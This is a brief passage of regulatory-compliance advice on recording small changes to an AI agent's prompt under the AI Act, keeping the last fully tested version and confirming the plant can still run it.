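Small changes, such as an extra sentence in the agent's prompt, need the same procedure, scaled to their effect. They could add up over time to a significant change in design under the AI Act, which would end an older system's exemption. The change record should list them all, along with the last version that passed every test. The plant should also confirm that it can still run that version, because a cloud supplier may have deleted it.
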